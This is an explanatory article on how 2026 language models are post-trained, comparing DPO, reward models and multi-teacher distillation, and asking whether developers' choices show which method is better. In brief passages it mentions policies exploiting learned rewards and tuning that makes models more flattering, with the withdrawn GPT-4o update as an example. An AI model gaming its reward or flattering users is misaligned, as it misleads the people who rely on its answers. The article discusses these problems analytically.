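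The method spread quickly. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists two more models that use it, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. Lambert adds NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten teachers, and Kimi K3, with nine. Microsoft was more conservative with MAI-Thinking-1. It fine-tuned one model on answers from three specialists, then ran more reinforcement learning. A team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence merged five specialists for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) by combining their weights directly, which took a few minutes.

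### A 2026 recipe that ends with a reward model

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon whose last stage is RLHF in nearly its traditional form. The policy answers 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, and a public 8-billion-parameter reward model scores the answers. GRPO then trains the policy on those scores, with a penalty for length.

The team added this stage because answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming much more useful, and because it had not checked final answers for harmful or incoherent content in any earlier stage. It chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the feedback would apply to the policy's own answers, which is consistent with the evidence for online training. It put the stage last and kept it short because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit, and this gives the policy less time to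 exploit it.

Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts worsened coding and instruction following, and prompts from HelpSteer3, a newer preference dataset, worsened scientific reasoning. With the filtered HH-RLHF prompts, the win rate on Arena-Hard 2.0 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while scores on mathematics and instruction following barely changed. Harmlessness was one of the aims, but Chang and colleagues report no measure of it for this stage. Their results show that a reward model can still raise a judge's preference for the model's answers late in a modern pipeline, but they do not show whether it made the model safer.

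### Where the old division went

The table shows how each recipe handles answers that a program cannot simply mark right or wrong.

| Model | Date | What judges the answers | How the policy learns from the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Reward model | PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Rejection sampling, later also PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | People and a reward model | Rejection sampling and DPO |
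| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | LLM judge | DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Reward models, in the last stage | Reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | Late 2025 | LLM judge, or the size of the model that wrote the answer | DPO |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | LLM judge with rubrics | Reinforcement learning, then distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | The policy itself, with rubrics | Reinforcement learning, then distillation |
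| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | Reward model | GRPO |

Most leading open recipes no longer use DPO. In the June 2026 Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who had worked with Lambert at Ai2, said that nearly everyone except Ai2 dropped it after R1. Lambert suggested that DPO still helps Ai2 because its model, Olmo 3, learned largely from other companies' models during SFT, which leaves minor flaws that DPO can fix. In his view, a developer that generates its own SFT data with reinforcement learning has fewer flaws to fix.

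*K2-Horizon* describes a small example of DPO-style training used to fix a fault. Long training had made the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models prone to repeating themselves in loops. The team fixed this with a brief final stage of training on preference pairs built from the models' own looping answers. The largest model had no such stage.

The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook, however, says that DPO and its relatives are "still used extensively in leading models" because they are simple. That may be true of smaller or less documented models, but the reports on the largest open models from 2026 fit Timbers's description better.

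Lambert said on the podcast that learned reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Checking programs and rubric-based judges now provide most of the reward. A developer that chooses reinforcement learning in 2026 may therefore not be using a reward model trained on preference pairs.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini

Much less is public about the assistants that prompted the argument. OpenAI has only outlined the reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT and GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues counted Claude among the reward-based systems in 2024. Lambert says that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training. The survey by Lambert and Timbers does not include a training recipe for any current version of GPT, Claude or Gemini.

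It is therefore reasonable to believe that reinforcement learning plays a large part in training these models. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the reward comes from people, AI judges or checking programs, how the companies weigh those signals, or whether they use a DPO-type loss at any stage. This evidence doesn't support claims such as "Claude uses PPO" or "Gemini doesn't use DPO".

Even a published recipe can be hard to classify. In June, Lambert and Timbers listed GLM-5, a Chinese model, as not using multi-teacher on-policy distillation, but by November Lambert's book listed it as using the method.

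### Does a company's choice show that a method is better?

There is a good case for taking these choices seriously. A large developer can try several methods on the model it intends to release, while most academic comparisons use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It can also run private tests that nobody outside the company has trained on and watch how real users respond. It has a lot to lose from a bad release, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

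People who work with a model every day may also notice things that benchmarks miss. Geng and Lambert mention that preference tuning improved Olmo 3's scores on hallucination tests, while the model seemed to hallucinate more in use. They traced the problem to length bias.

But Meta had similar resources and incentives when it tried PPO for Llama 3 and chose DPO. In 2024 the argument from deployment could therefore support either family, depending on the company. Meta chose DPO partly because it needed less compute, so even a large developer's direct comparison doesn't settle which method gives better answers when compute isn't a constraint.

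A recipe can also spread because it fits how a company is staffed and organised, even where another would produce a slightly better model. Lambert said on Interconnects that Olmo 3's training had pushed against the limits of what Ai2 could organise, which is part of why its recipe stayed simple. Specialist models suit large companies because separate teams can build them in parallel, but this arrangement has technical drawbacks. NVIDIA found that teachers from very different training pipelines did not combine well, a problem it ran into because it had developed the teachers and the student at the same time.

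Reasoning tasks also favor reinforcement learning, which makes good use of answers that a program can check, as the programming trials showed. Once a company has built the systems for this, using them for preferences as well costs relatively little. Lambert therefore expects the spread of reasoning models to bring more investment back to reinforcement learning for preference tuning. So DPO could decline even if it were just as good at teaching a model to be honest or considerate.

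Agreement among developers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read one another's reports. Several companies adopted multi-teacher distillation within months of Xiaomi's publication, so their choices are not independent tests. Timbers thought that some changes were "driven by what's in fashion" more than by careful experiments. His example was Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers kept a traditional RLHF stage after others had dropped theirs and gained a great deal from it. He also noted that the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 teams recommend opposite schedules for sampling temperature during reinforcement learning, with one team lowering it over time and the other raising it. Each schedule may be right for its own pipeline, but at least one would be a mistake for other developers to copy as a general rule.

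DPO's results also depend on the rest of the pipeline. Geng and Lambert report that the SFT model with the lower score could end up far ahead after both models went through DPO. A company that picks its SFT model before trying DPO might therefore reject DPO because of that choice.

The most serious difficulty is that companies are rewarded for models that people choose to use and pay for, which overlaps with alignment quality but isn't the same thing. The GPT-4o update and the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick both did well on measures of what users like. If a method makes a model slightly more flattering, that may show up as an improvement on commercial measures. Private evaluations help only if they test for the right failures.

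Deployment is thus good evidence that a method works at scale and is worth its cost to the company, and some evidence that it produces capable, popular models. It provides little evidence about honesty or rare harms, and even less about whether PPO would beat DPO on the same feedback.

### What developers would have to disclose

A fuller list of training stages alone would not change this. Outsiders would also need to see how the deployed model compares with a matched model tuned with the method the company rejected, on honesty, sycophancy and harmful behaviour as well as popularity. A company could publish this comparison without releasing either model.

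It would help to know how the company chose its method, including which tests could block a release and which measure took priority when the results conflicted. OpenAI disclosed some of this after the GPT-4o update. Similar accounts of ordinary releases would show whether safety and honesty influenced the choice. Rates of serious failures in use before and after a change of method would be even more informative, provided the company also reported what else had changed.

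*K2-Horizon* provides much of this for open models. It includes 380 checkpoints covering every training stage of its six models, along with training data, logs and code. Researchers can run the same conduct tests before and after a stage to see what it changed. To compare the two families, someone would still have to start from one of those checkpoints and train the branch that the release lacks.
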